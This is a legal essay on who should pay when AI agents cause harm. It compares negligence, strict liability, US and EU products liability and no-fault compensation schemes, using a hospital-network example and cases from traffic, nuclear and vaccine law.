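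He puts more weight on external benefits. Because some consumers have mental health problems, a developer that has to pay for every harm might avoid consumer chatbots and sell equally profitable services to businesses instead.

Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would deal with external benefits by combining strict liability with subsidies. In the example with $10 million of external benefits, a grant of slightly more than $3 million a year would make the release profitable. Ramakrishnan doubts that officials could estimate the benefits of a technology with so many unpredictable uses. He also points out that a general grant would not change how the model behaves. Suppose a user asks for code that could be used in an attack but probably won't be. A developer that must pay for any attack still has a reason to make the model refuse, however large its grant.

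The second objection is stronger. The first also applies to negligence, since a jury deciding whether a release was reasonable has to estimate the same benefits as the officials do. Juries do have the advantage of considering one decision at a time, after an accident has shown what was at stake.

Strict liability could discourage useful AI, but how much is an empirical question. Ramakrishnan mentions vaccines, some of which liability has probably driven from the market or made scarcer. Weil thinks such fears about AI are overstated, because a technology as valuable as its supporters expect would attract investment even if developers paid for all the harm it caused. Both could be right about different products. A profitable coding agent would probably survive strict liability, but a free model that mainly helps outside researchers might not.

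### Developers that cannot pay

The calculation so far assumes that the developer can pay $2 billion. If it has only $600 million, a disruption would bankrupt it, and the hospitals would recover at most $600 million.

Under strict liability, the developer would lose its $600 million in any disruption, whether or not it had installed safeguard A. The safeguard lowers the chance of a disruption by 0.6 percentage points, which is worth $3.6 million a year to the developer. Because safeguard A costs $5 million, the developer would not install it.

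Under negligence, safeguard A also means that the developer owes nothing if a disruption occurs. Without it, the developer would be negligent and have a 1% chance each year of losing $600 million, an expected cost of $6 million a year. The safeguard is therefore worth $6 million a year to the developer, and the developer buys it.

| What the developer has to lose | Strict liability | Negligence |
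|---|---|---|
| Less than $500 million | Skips A | Skips A |
| $500 million to about $833 million | Skips A | Buys A |
| More than about $833 million | Buys A | Buys A |

Negligence fails too below $500 million, because 1% of what the developer can lose is then less than the price of the safeguard.

The developer with $600 million would also release the agent under strict liability. Without A, it earns $10 million a year and expects to pay $6 million in damages. The hospitals' expected loss is then $20 million a year, of which they recover $6 million and bear $14 million. They bear only $8 million under negligence, so a rule meant to help victims would leave them worse off. Strict liability would keep the agent off the market only if the developer had more than $1.25 billion to lose.

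The largest frontier developers could probably survive a $2 billion judgment, but Ramakrishnan is thinking of much larger disasters. He imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release its model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Under strict liability, either catastrophe would bankrupt the developer, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer release. Negligence gives it some reason to do so, because a jury might find that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers could tell its managers that better testing might save the company under negligence, but not under strict liability.

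His other example, with a $200 billion catastrophe and a developer worth $5 billion, shows that negligence has this advantage only when the required care costs less than the liability it removes. Under strict liability, the developer would stop at the basic level of safety, since moving to the advanced level costs another $40 million and lowers its expected payment by only $25 million. Under negligence, its decision depends on what the jury requires. If the advanced level counts as reasonable care, the developer will spend the extra $40 million to avoid an expected $50 million in damages. But the Hand formula requires the comprehensive level, which costs $190 million more than the basic one, so a purely self-interested developer would stay at the basic level and risk bankruptcy.

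#### Charging for a catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil (2024) proposes a different solution to the insolvency problem. He wants courts to apply strict liability and to award punitive damages much more widely. In an AXRP interview, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he discusses lawsuits over "nearly catastrophic" disasters. If a court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe, it can charge for the risk when the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident.

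Suppose a weakness in an AI agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 million a year, but the developer could never pay the full $1 trillion. The same weakness has a 5% chance each year of causing an accident that costs $10 million. If courts added $2 billion in punitive damages after each smaller accident, the developer would expect to pay $100 million a year in punitive damages, which would give it a reason to fix the weakness before a catastrophe happened.

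These payments would put a price on the risk rather than punish the developer for behaving badly, which is the usual reason for punitive damages. American law would have to change a good deal to allow them. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that the Constitution rarely permits punitive damages of much more than nine times the compensation, and these would be 200 times the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that had never happened.

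The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first and having the same cause. Whether they would is also an empirical question, and past accidents may not be enough to answer it, because new models can fail in new ways. The developer must also be able to pay the $2 billion. Henson would address insolvency by requiring insurance modelled on the nuclear industry's.

### Misuse

Strict liability is easiest to defend when a model does something harmful on its own. It is harder to defend when a person misuses the model. Ramakrishnan gives three examples:

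- A model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet.
- A model makes it easy to send large numbers of emails, and a criminal uses it to spread malware.
- A university carelessly fine-tunes a model for diagnosing rare diseases, and a patient receives a wrong diagnosis.

Under a general rule of strict liability, the model's developer would pay in all three cases. Ramakrishnan thinks almost no court would accept this, and he is surely right. Nobody expects a publisher to pay when a burglar has learned about locks from one of its books. He adds that developers would struggle to buy insurance, because no insurer could foresee all the ways people might misuse a general-purpose model.

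Few scholars are committed to such a broad rule. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, recommend different forms of liability for different uses and harms, and *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also rejects blanket strict liability. A narrower rule could cover only harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to design a new pathogen, and would exclude email.

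Ramakrishnan objects that nobody can draw a clear line between models that are abnormally dangerous and models that are not. A model that can carry out a long attack on a power grid without help seems abnormally dangerous. One that finds weaknesses in complicated software might be, and one that finds mistakes in a student's program is not. He argues that the only sensible way to separate them is to consider how much risk each adds and how good the reasons for releasing it are, as courts already do in negligence cases.

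The line would therefore be disputed, but courts already decide which explosives and animals are abnormally dangerous without abandoning strict liability. A legislature could also define the category by the size of the harm. The hospital would then know that it had a claim once its losses passed the threshold, and nobody would have to classify the agent's skills. A size threshold would not answer the objection about misuse, though, because the developer of the email model might still have to pay if the malware did enough damage.

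### Evidence

Under strict liability, a hospital that sued would only have to prove that the agent caused the disruption, not that a missing safeguard would have prevented it.

Causation may still be difficult to prove if a criminal attacked the hospital and it is unclear how much a model helped him. Ramakrishnan suspects that judges would either quietly remain more generous about causation when the developer had clearly been careless, or dismiss more claims against careless developers.

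People disagree about whether strict liability would encourage testing. A commenter on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* argues that it would, because a company that has to pay for harm whether or not it was at fault loses less by finding out about a danger.

Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would be at most a partial solution, because victims could still use test results to prove causation or seek punitive damages. Developers would also have more reason to hide evidence of causation, because a victim who proved causation would no longer have to prove carelessness.

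Publishing the weights is one way for a developer to hide its model's role in the harm. Suppose publication removed the safeguards and raised the chance of a disruption to 1%, but the hospitals could identify the model in only a tenth of cases. The developer's expected damages would be $2 million a year, compared with $8 million if it kept the agent on its own computers. If it could still earn its $5 million, publishing would be profitable under strict liability and keeping the agent on its own computers would not, even though publishing is more dangerous. Under negligence law, a jury could at least find that publishing the weights was careless.

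Negligence lawsuits can also bring a company's conduct to light. Ramakrishnan cites studies that found that damage to a company's reputation deters it more than the money it loses in court. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, so they would have less reason to look for embarrassing documents. But he does not think this justifies making injured people do extra work for the public's benefit, and those who want punitive damages will look anyway.

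Researchers could settle much of this disagreement with evidence, for example by comparing how much companies test under different liability rules or by seeing whether insurers agree to cover misuse. But such evidence could not settle whether a hospital should bear a loss because the agent that caused it benefits other people.

### Vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer must usually pay for torts that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. Some scholars would apply this rule to AI, so that a user or developer would pay whenever an AI system did something that would be a tort if a human did it. The developer's own care would not matter, but the victim would still have to show that the system had behaved wrongfully. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill with a similar rule for cases where the user and any company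 that modified the model are not at fault.

This would help a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent. Fraud is a tort, so the developer would have to pay as if an employee had committed it.

The comparison with employees works less well in other cases. An employer is not normally liable for what an employee does for reasons unrelated to the job, so Ramakrishnan doubts that the rule would cover an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger along the way. A downloaded model also does not work for its developer in any ordinary sense.

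Careless behaviour by a model is also hard to define. If the coding agent breaks into a hospital's network, a court can compare it with a human hacker. If it writes faulty code that brings the network down, the court would have to decide whether the agent had been negligent. One suggestion is to compare a model's error rate with that of competent professionals. But Ramakrishnan points out that if nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, their error rate will be the same as the model's, so the model can never fall below the standard.

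He also worries about which safeguards developers would choose. A company could train its model to refuse suspicious requests, or it could have its staff verify users' identities before giving them access to a dangerous capability. Vicarious liability depends on whether the model behaved reasonably, so the company would have a reason to train the model even if identity checks prevented more harm.

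*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and would make companies criminally liable for what their models do. One commenter objects that when a dog bites someone, the owner should pay for the stitches, but the law should not treat him as if he had bitten the victim himself. The post's author replies that an AI is more like an employee than a dog, and American law does sometimes allow prosecutors to charge a company over an employee's crime. In those cases, however, a human has committed the crime. If a model causes harm although everyone at the company took due care, there is a good argument for making the company pay, but nobody's conduct deserves punishment.

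## When does a known but tolerated risk make a product defective?

Products liability lies between negligence and strict liability. A hospital that sues under it need not prove that the developer was careless, but must prove that the coding agent was defective and that the defect caused the loss. A dangerous product is not necessarily defective. Kitchen knives cut people every day, but few people think their makers should pay for the injuries.

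American law recognises three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's design, such as a crack in one bottle out of a million. The maker has to pay even if no inspection could have found the crack, so the law tolerates no residual risk from these defects. This rule will rarely help anyone harmed by AI, because all copies of a model are identical. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger. The third kind is a defect in the design itself, and many serious claims about AI models will be of this kind. American courts have two tests for it.

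### What consumers expect

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. A product can therefore carry a familiar risk without being defective. Under the commentary to the Second Restatement, for example, good whiskey is not defective merely because it makes some people drunk. Welzel's theory of social adequacy excused accepted dangers for much the same reason, and the test has the same weakness. Once everybody knows that chatbots invent facts, a chatbot that does so is no more dangerous than consumers expect, even if the developer could have prevented the error cheaply.

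Under the test, it also doesn't matter whether the developer weighed a risk and found it acceptable. A company that buys an agent to tidy up its code does not expect it to bring down a hospital network, and a calculation showing that the risk was worth taking would not change what the company expects.

In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), California's Supreme Court limited the consumer expectations test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Jurors know that a car should not explode while waiting at a traffic light, but they need experts to tell them how its frame should behave in a particular collision, so courts apply the risk-benefit test to that question instead. Many failures of AI agents would probably also be too technical for jurors to judge from everyday experience.

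Bystanders do badly under the test because they may have no expectations of the product. Ramakrishnan cites a case brought against a fertiliser manufacturer by victims of a bomb that a criminal had made from its product. A federal appeals court dismissed their claim in 1998 because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. Ramakrishnan thinks the court should have considered what the victims could reasonably expect. If courts applied that court's reasoning to AI, a hospital harmed by a criminal's use of an agent would lose its case whenever the agent had worked as the criminal wanted.

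### Risk against utility

The other test resembles the Hand formula. Under the Third Restatement's volume on products liability (1998), a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. The claimant has to identify the alternative, and the court compares its cost and drawbacks with the harm it would prevent.

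California's version is more favorable to claimants. Under the jury instruction that Ramakrishnan quotes, the claimant must show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the defendant must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The feasibility of a safer design is only one of the things the jury considers. The defendant's burden could matter a good deal to frontier developers, because the benefits of a general-purpose model are so hard to measure. Developers would bear the uncertainty that hurts the claimant in an ordinary negligence case.

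Where the claimant must show a safer alternative, a useful product is normally not defective if nobody knows how to build a safer version, however dangerous it is. Courts make an exception only for products with very little social value, such as the Restatement's example of an exploding cigar. Weil's complaint about negligence therefore applies here too, since nobody can name an alternative design for a model whose misbehaviour current science cannot prevent. Ramakrishnan's answer was that a jury can find the release itself careless. That answer is harder to use in products liability, because a popular model has far more social value than the products the exception covers.

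Ramakrishnan also objects that the word "design" directs jurors to the wrong thing. Engineers choose a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, and a claimant can sensibly attack that choice. But engineers don't plan most of a model's behaviour, which emerges during training. If the developer's mistake was to release the model after too little testing, asking about alternative designs will confuse the jury. The question fits even worse if employees monitoring for misuse missed an attack, because then nothing was wrong with the model.

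Catherine Sharkey, a leading supporter of products liability for AI, replies that claimants can cite choices about training data and testing as evidence of a bad design. That works in many cases, and claimants can usually add a negligence claim in the rest. But in a 1998 case about a Chevrolet Blazer, a California appeals court held that General Motors could not have designed the car negligently if its design was not defective. So a jury that finds no defect in a model might also have to reject a claim that the developer designed it carelessly.

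### Products that nobody can make safe

The law accepts a known danger in some medicines. Comment k to the Second Restatement calls certain products "unavoidably unsafe". Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which sometimes caused serious harm, but the disease was fatal. The vaccine was not defective if the manufacturer prepared it properly and warned of the danger. The comment also covers some new drugs whose safety nobody can yet guarantee, as long as the available experience justifies selling them.

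Comment k is very close to permissible risk. The product must be useful, the danger must be one that nobody can remove, and the manufacturer must take the precautions that remain. But comment k removes the manufacturer's strict liability to pay, whereas permissible risk removes only criminal guilt. Under comment k, the patient who suffers the side effect bears the loss unless the manufacturer was careless.

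Courts disagree about whether comment k protects all prescription drugs or only those that pass a separate risk-benefit test. The Third Restatement protects manufacturers more than comment k does. It treats a drug's design as defective only if no reasonable doctor who knew the drug's risks and benefits would prescribe the drug to any class of patients.

A frontier developer could argue that its model is also useful and impossible to make completely safe. But a patient who takes a risky medicine usually hopes to benefit from it, a doctor has judged the risk worth taking for that patient, and a regulator has examined the drug. None of this is true of a hospital harmed by another company's use of a coding agent. A warning to the agent's buyer does not protect the hospital either. The comparison with medicine is more convincing for a model that doctors use on informed patients than for an agent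 operating freely on the internet.

### The European definition

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), will apply different rules to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Models already on the market by then stay under the 1985 directive, so developers and claimants may argue about when an update turns an old model into a new product.

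The new directive expressly counts software as a product. DataGuidance's *EU* reports that one of the directive's recitals says the developer of an AI system should be treated as a manufacturer. If another company builds a defective model into its own product, an injured person may be able to claim against both companies.

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. This test resembles the consumer-expectations test, except that what people are entitled to expect may differ from what buyers actually expect. A court can therefore protect a bystander who has never heard of the product, and widespread knowledge that a product is bad need not excuse it. The court must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, the foreseeable effect of other connected products on the product, and the product's ability to keep learning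 after release. A better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective.

The definition allows for tolerated risk, because nobody is entitled to expect perfect safety. In a 2009 case under the old law, about airbags that had gone off by mistake, the Federal Court of Justice considered whether a safer design was available and reasonable. If the danger could not be avoided, the manufacturer had to weigh it against the product's usefulness before deciding whether to sell it, and had to warn users. In design cases, a German civil court may therefore do much of the same weighing as a criminal court deciding whether a risk was permitted.

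**Proof.** The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has presented a plausible claim, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must also presume certain facts unless the developer disproves them:

- It presumes a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
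- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect.
- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the presumed fact is likely.

Ramakrishnan wants a similar malfunction rule for negligence, but under his rule a developer could defend itself by proving that it had been careful. Under the directive, the developer has to show that the product was not defective or that the defect did not cause the damage, and proof of careful testing is not enough.

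The rules are not entirely consistent. Wagner (2026) points out in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, that breaching a mandatory safety rule seems to make a product defective under one article but only to raise a presumption that it is defective under another. He expects that the European Court of Justice will have to resolve this.

**Updates.** A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect was caused by software within the manufacturer's control, including a faulty update or a failure to supply an update needed for safety. Software is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer can update it. If users publish a way to switch off a hosted agent's safeguards, its developer therefore cannot avoid liability by proving that the safeguards worked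 at release. The duty to monitor in German criminal law has a similar effect, but liability there also requires proof of carelessness.

### Unknown risks and permitted risks

The directive still offers manufacturers a development-risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The relevant knowledge is what existed at release and during any later period when the manufacturer controlled the product. The wording does not make clear whether a discovery made after release also defeats the defence against claims from people who were injured before the discovery.

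"Objective" means that the manufacturer's ignorance is no excuse. In 1997 the European Court of Justice ruled, under the old directive, that the test includes the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry's usual practice. A frontier developer could therefore lose the defence over a published paper that none of its engineers had read.

The defence and permissible risk both protect someone who has caused harm through a useful new technology, so it is easy to confuse them. They differ at nearly every step:

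| Step | Permissible risk | Development-risk defence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the danger | The danger may be well known | Nobody could have discovered the defect |
| Usefulness | The activity must be useful | Irrelevant |
| Precautions | The person must take all due precautions | Precautions do not help if the defect was discoverable |
| Proof | The prosecution must prove that the risk was not permitted | The manufacturer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable |
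| Result | No criminal guilt | No payment under the directive |

Permissible risk concerns what a person may do despite knowing the danger, whereas the development-risk defence concerns what anyone could have known. A developer that has measured a 0.4% chance of disruption may have a good argument that the risk was permitted, but it can't use the development-risk defence, because its own measurement shows that the risk could be known. It could still argue that the agent was not defective.

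In 1995 the German Federal Court of Justice decided a case about a mineral-water bottle that had exploded because of a fine crack. The manufacturer argued that no available inspection could have found the crack. The court rejected this defence because the industry knew that a few bottles would have such cracks, even though nobody could tell which. According to Wagner, the court allows the defence only for faults of design or instruction, although scholars dispute its reasoning. In a criminal case, by contrast, a bottler that had used the best inspection available would probably have stayed within the permitted risk.

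Whether the developer of a foundation model could have known about a defect depends largely on how generally a court describes it. Developers know that agents sometimes attack systems they were not asked to touch, but perhaps nobody could have found the specific, obscure sequence of instructions that makes an agent delete backups. Criminal courts prefer general descriptions when they decide what was foreseeable. If a civil court did the same, the defence that a defect was undiscoverable would almost never apply.

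This defence has covered very little so far. Wagner knows of no case in Germany in forty years in which a manufacturer used it successfully. One reason is that courts judge a product by the safety technology available when it went on the market, so a product that lacks a safeguard nobody had yet invented is not defective in the first place.

Even a narrow defence could matter to the victims of early accidents. Gless and Wohlers suggested that strict civil liability might cover the short period when criminal law excuses a manufacturer because the first warnings are too weak. In their roadworks example, more testing in sunlight would probably have revealed the defect, so the manufacturer would have to pay. But if the defect was undiscoverable, the early victims would get no compensation under the directive, and the manufacturer would not be convicted either.

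### What the member states have done

Member states may keep existing laws that make manufacturers liable for development risks. They may also introduce such laws for particular categories of products if the laws serve the public interest and are proportionate, but they must first notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion. A state could therefore remove the development risk defence for foundation models.

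Few member states seem inclined to exclude the development risk defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, updated August 2026) lists nine that had chosen to keep it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Finland's draft law continues to exclude it. Germany is keeping its long-standing exception for products containing genetically modified organisms, which are denied the defence because their risks are especially hard to predict. Wagner sees no reason to extend this exception and thinks that liability for development risks should apply to every kind of product or to none. That view is hard to reconcile with his support for the genetic engineering rule. If unpredictability justifies stricter liability for genetically modified organisms, the same argument applies at least as well to foundation models.

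A directive does not bind companies directly, so each state must write it into national law, and the deadline for this one is 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so by late summer. Twelve more states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since passed its law in the Bundestag on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. If a state misses the deadline, an injured person there would probably have to start with the old national law, which courts should read in line with the directive as far as they can.

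The directive allows little variation, but the national laws will not be identical. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts drop the word "excessive" from the presumption about difficulties of proof. If these drafts become law, it may be easier to sue over an opaque AI model in Finland or Sweden than in Germany.

### The hospital example again

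In the hospital example, an American court using the risk-utility test would find the agent defective without safeguard A, which prevents more loss than it costs, but probably not without safeguard B, which costs more than the loss it prevents. In California, however, the developer would have to prove that the agent's benefits outweighed its risks. Under the consumer-expectations test, the agent might be defective even with both safeguards. A European court would consider how much safety patients were entitled to expect, and could easily decide that they need not accept an agent that shuts down the computers keeping them alive. The development-risk defence would fail because the developer knew the chance of a disruption. Injured patients would then have a good claim, but a hospital that is a company or a public body could not recover its own losses under the directive, because it compensates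 only human beings.

### Harm outside the rules

That last result follows from the directive's origins in consumer protection. The directive also excludes damage to property used only for professional purposes and to data used for professional purposes. Wagner calls the consequences absurd. If a defective product causes a road accident, the owner of a private car can use the new law, but the owner of a delivery van cannot. Businesses have to rely on ordinary tort law, which in Germany requires fault. Since a 1968 case about chickens that died after a vaccination, German courts have eased that burden by making the manufacturer prove that it was not to blame.

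Neither the EU directive nor US products liability normally compensates people who lose only money. The directive covers financial losses that result from an injury, damaged property or destroyed private data, but not losses from an AI agent's bad investment. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the seller's liability for injuries with JPMorgan's practice of leaving a client to bear an agent's losses.

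American law does not treat services as products. A customer who uses a model through a website never receives a copy of it, so the model may count as a service, but the courts have not settled how the distinction applies to AI. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court held that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, and a federal court in Florida said the same of a chatbot in the *Garcia* case. In 2023 a California state judge ruled that social media platforms were not products, though she let negligence claims proceed. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in Congress, would classify AI systems as products, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

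The European directive has largely answered that question for software but has left a similar one about information open. In the *Krone* case of 2021, a newspaper had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The European Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Wagner concludes that the new directive would not cover grossly wrong medical advice from a chatbot either, even if someone fell ill. The directive seems to cover a coding agent that deletes a hospital's files, but it may not cover one that tells an employee to delete them. This distinction is strange, since the developer may have made the same mistake in both cases.

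**Internal deployment.** American products liability does not reach models that nobody has sold or distributed. The directive is broader because its definition of a manufacturer includes someone who develops a product for their own use, and it covers products put into service, meaning first used in the EU in the course of business. A developer that runs an unreleased agent in Paris might therefore have to compensate anyone the agent injures. But most frontier developers are based in the United States, and a model they first use on computers in California has arguably not been put into service in the EU, even if it breaks into a European network.

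**Free release of weights.** The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Software does not qualify just because it is free, since the law also covers free products that a company supplies as part of its business. The exemption would probably not protect a free tool that a business offers on its website. A company that publishes weights to attract customers is probably liable too, while a university that publishes them for research may be exempt, even though the danger to the hospital is the same.

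If someone downloads the model, removes its safeguards and offers the new version to others, they can become liable as a manufacturer. The original developer may still be liable too, because another person's contribution to the damage does not reduce liability for a defect. A claimant could argue that the safeguards were never adequate if anyone could remove them in an afternoon.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

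In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to address some of these gaps through each country's fault-based tort law. It would have given claimants access to evidence about AI systems and, in some cases, a presumption that the defendant's fault had caused the harm. Claimants would still have needed to establish fault, so a developer that took due care would generally not have been liable.

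The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. Wagner thinks this was right, and would leave harm to privacy and reputation to national courts, which can weigh it against freedom of information. His argument is persuasive for defamation by a chatbot, but less so for a small business hacked by an AI agent. The business may have to prove fault in a technology it cannot inspect, and it does not benefit from the new directive's rules on evidence.

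Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the European Parliament returned to the subject of AI liability in October 2026. Socialist and Green members called for a new liability law, while the centre-right replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety, was enough. But the AI Act mainly regulates what companies must do, and a fine for breaking it does not compensate the person who was hurt. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants the new law to cover testing and development as well as finished products. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that recent incidents had shown that neither the public nor European businesses were fully protected when AI companies ran risky experiments. Extending liability to testing would help those businesses only if the new law also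 let them claim for their own losses.

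## Does permission to take a risk remove the duty to pay for the harm?

In Germany, a careful driver who hits a child running out from between parked cars commits no crime, but section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act* still requires the car's keeper, usually its owner, to pay the child's medical bills. The keeper is liable even if nobody did anything wrong, unless the accident resulted from force majeure, meaning an extraordinary outside event such as a natural disaster.

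Section 18 presumes that the driver was at fault, but a driver who proves otherwise owes nothing unless he is also the keeper. The keeper may therefore have to pay for an accident even if the prosecutor has no case and the driver owes nothing.

A technical failure does not normally count as force majeure, because it is part of the danger of running a car. The same is true when software is driving, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). A driver's sudden illness also comes from inside the car, so the keeper in the Aschaffenburg accident would have owed compensation for the two deaths even if the manufacturer had stayed within the permitted risk.

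In return, section 12 caps the keeper's liability without fault at €5 million per accident for all deaths and injuries together and €1 million for property. Both caps double if an automated driving function caused the damage. A victim who can prove carelessness may claim more under ordinary tort law. Keepers must also carry insurance. *Insurance against civil liability in respect of the use of motor vehicles*, a German government guide, gives the minimum cover for injuries as €7.5 million. The victim can claim directly from the insurer without waiting for anyone to establish who was at fault.

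This protects victims well, but the responsible company does not always pay. When software causes a crash, the insurer can try to recover the payout from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages report that such claims often fail because the software is complicated and the insurer has limited access to its data. The cost then stays with the keepers and their insurers.

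A similar law for AI would have to define who the keeper of a model is. A developer that runs the model on its own computers resembles both a keeper and a manufacturer. If the developer has published the weights, each person who runs a copy looks more like a keeper, and many of them could not pay for a serious accident. German courts do not extend strict liability to new technologies by analogy, so the legislature would have to make this choice.

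### Nuclear power

American nuclear law combines a licence with a duty to pay, on a much larger scale. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when companies were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on their liability. The owners of a reactor must take on all liability to the public for a nuclear accident, so victims do not have to work out whether a supplier was to blame. The money comes in layers, for which the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives these figures:

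| Layer | Who pays | Maximum per accident |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Second | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $0.8 billion |
| Beyond the cap | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

The cap is therefore about $16.3 billion. Owners pay into the second layer only after an accident has used up the first, and no more than $24.7 million per reactor each year. At that rate, victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for all the money.

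The Act requires owners to give up most of their legal defences only after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", which means a severe release of radiation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, did not classify even the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island as one.

The insurers still paid quickly after that accident. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, money was available by the time Pennsylvania's governor recommended that pregnant women and families with young children leave the area. Insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They paid about $71 million in all, including legal costs, though the last lawsuit did not end until 2003.

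Supporters of the Act point to this kind of reliable payment. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because it spares reactor owners the full cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 disaster at Fukushima in Japan involved three reactors and caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, so Congress would have to decide who bore the other $42 billion or more. No American accident has exceeded the first layer, so nobody knows how well the second would work.

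Copying these layers for frontier AI would be harder because there are far fewer developers than reactors. If five developers each contributed $158 million after an accident, the second layer would hold $790 million. With $500 million of insurance, the total would be $1.29 billion, well short of the $2 billion loss in the hospital example. To match the $15 billion nuclear pool, each developer would have to contribute $3 billion. The largest could perhaps afford that, but a smaller competitor might not.

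### Vaccines

American vaccine law protects the manufacturer more and moves most of the cost to a fund. By the mid-1980s, lawsuits had led several companies to stop making childhood vaccines, and Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. Someone who believes a covered vaccine injured them must first apply to a federal compensation programme. They do not have to prove the manufacturer was careless or the vaccine defective. If the injury is on an official list and appeared within the listed time, the law presumes the vaccine caused it, unless the government proves another cause.

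A tax on each dose pays for the awards. A claimant can reject the result and sue the manufacturer, but the Act restricts these lawsuits. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the Act bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) calls this kind of no-fault compensation the "net" and considers it for harm caused by AI agents. Such a scheme separates compensation from blame more completely than the traffic and nuclear schemes do, because the victim does not have to identify anyone who should pay. It also suits products that greatly benefit people other than their users, such as childhood vaccines, since a vaccinated child helps protect other children.

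But manufacturers pay the same tax whatever their safety record. The fund therefore gives them little reason to make vaccines safer, and the public has to rely on regulators for that. This would be a drawback for foundation models if their oversight is as weak as Ramakrishnan believes. The official list of injuries would also be hard to reproduce. Doctors know roughly which injuries can follow a particular vaccine and how soon they appear, but nobody could write a similar list for a coding agent. A hospital would therefore often have to prove that an agent had caused its network to fail, which might be the hardest part of an ordinary lawsuit too.

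### The ship and the dock

All three of these schemes come from statutes, but judges have sometimes made a blameless person pay without a statute requiring it. The best-known American example is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910). In November 1905 the steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at a dock in Duluth when a storm began. By the time the crew had finished, the wind was blowing at 50 miles an hour and no tug would come out. The crew kept the ship tied to the dock and replaced each rope as it wore through, sometimes with a stronger one. The waves repeatedly threw the ship against the dock, which suffered $500 of damage.

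The court found that the crew had shown good judgement, and that leaving would have been highly imprudent. The shipowner still had to pay, because he had saved his ship by letting it damage someone else's dock. The court compared this with taking a valuable cable lying there. However justified the crew would have been in using the cable, its owner could have claimed its value. Similarly, section 904 of the German Civil Code requires an owner to let others damage his property if this is necessary to prevent a much greater loss, but allows him to demand compensation.

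Two judges dissented. Justice Lewis thought a crew who had taken due care were not at fault, so the damage was an unavoidable accident. He added that people who build docks and do business with shipowners accept the risk of storms.

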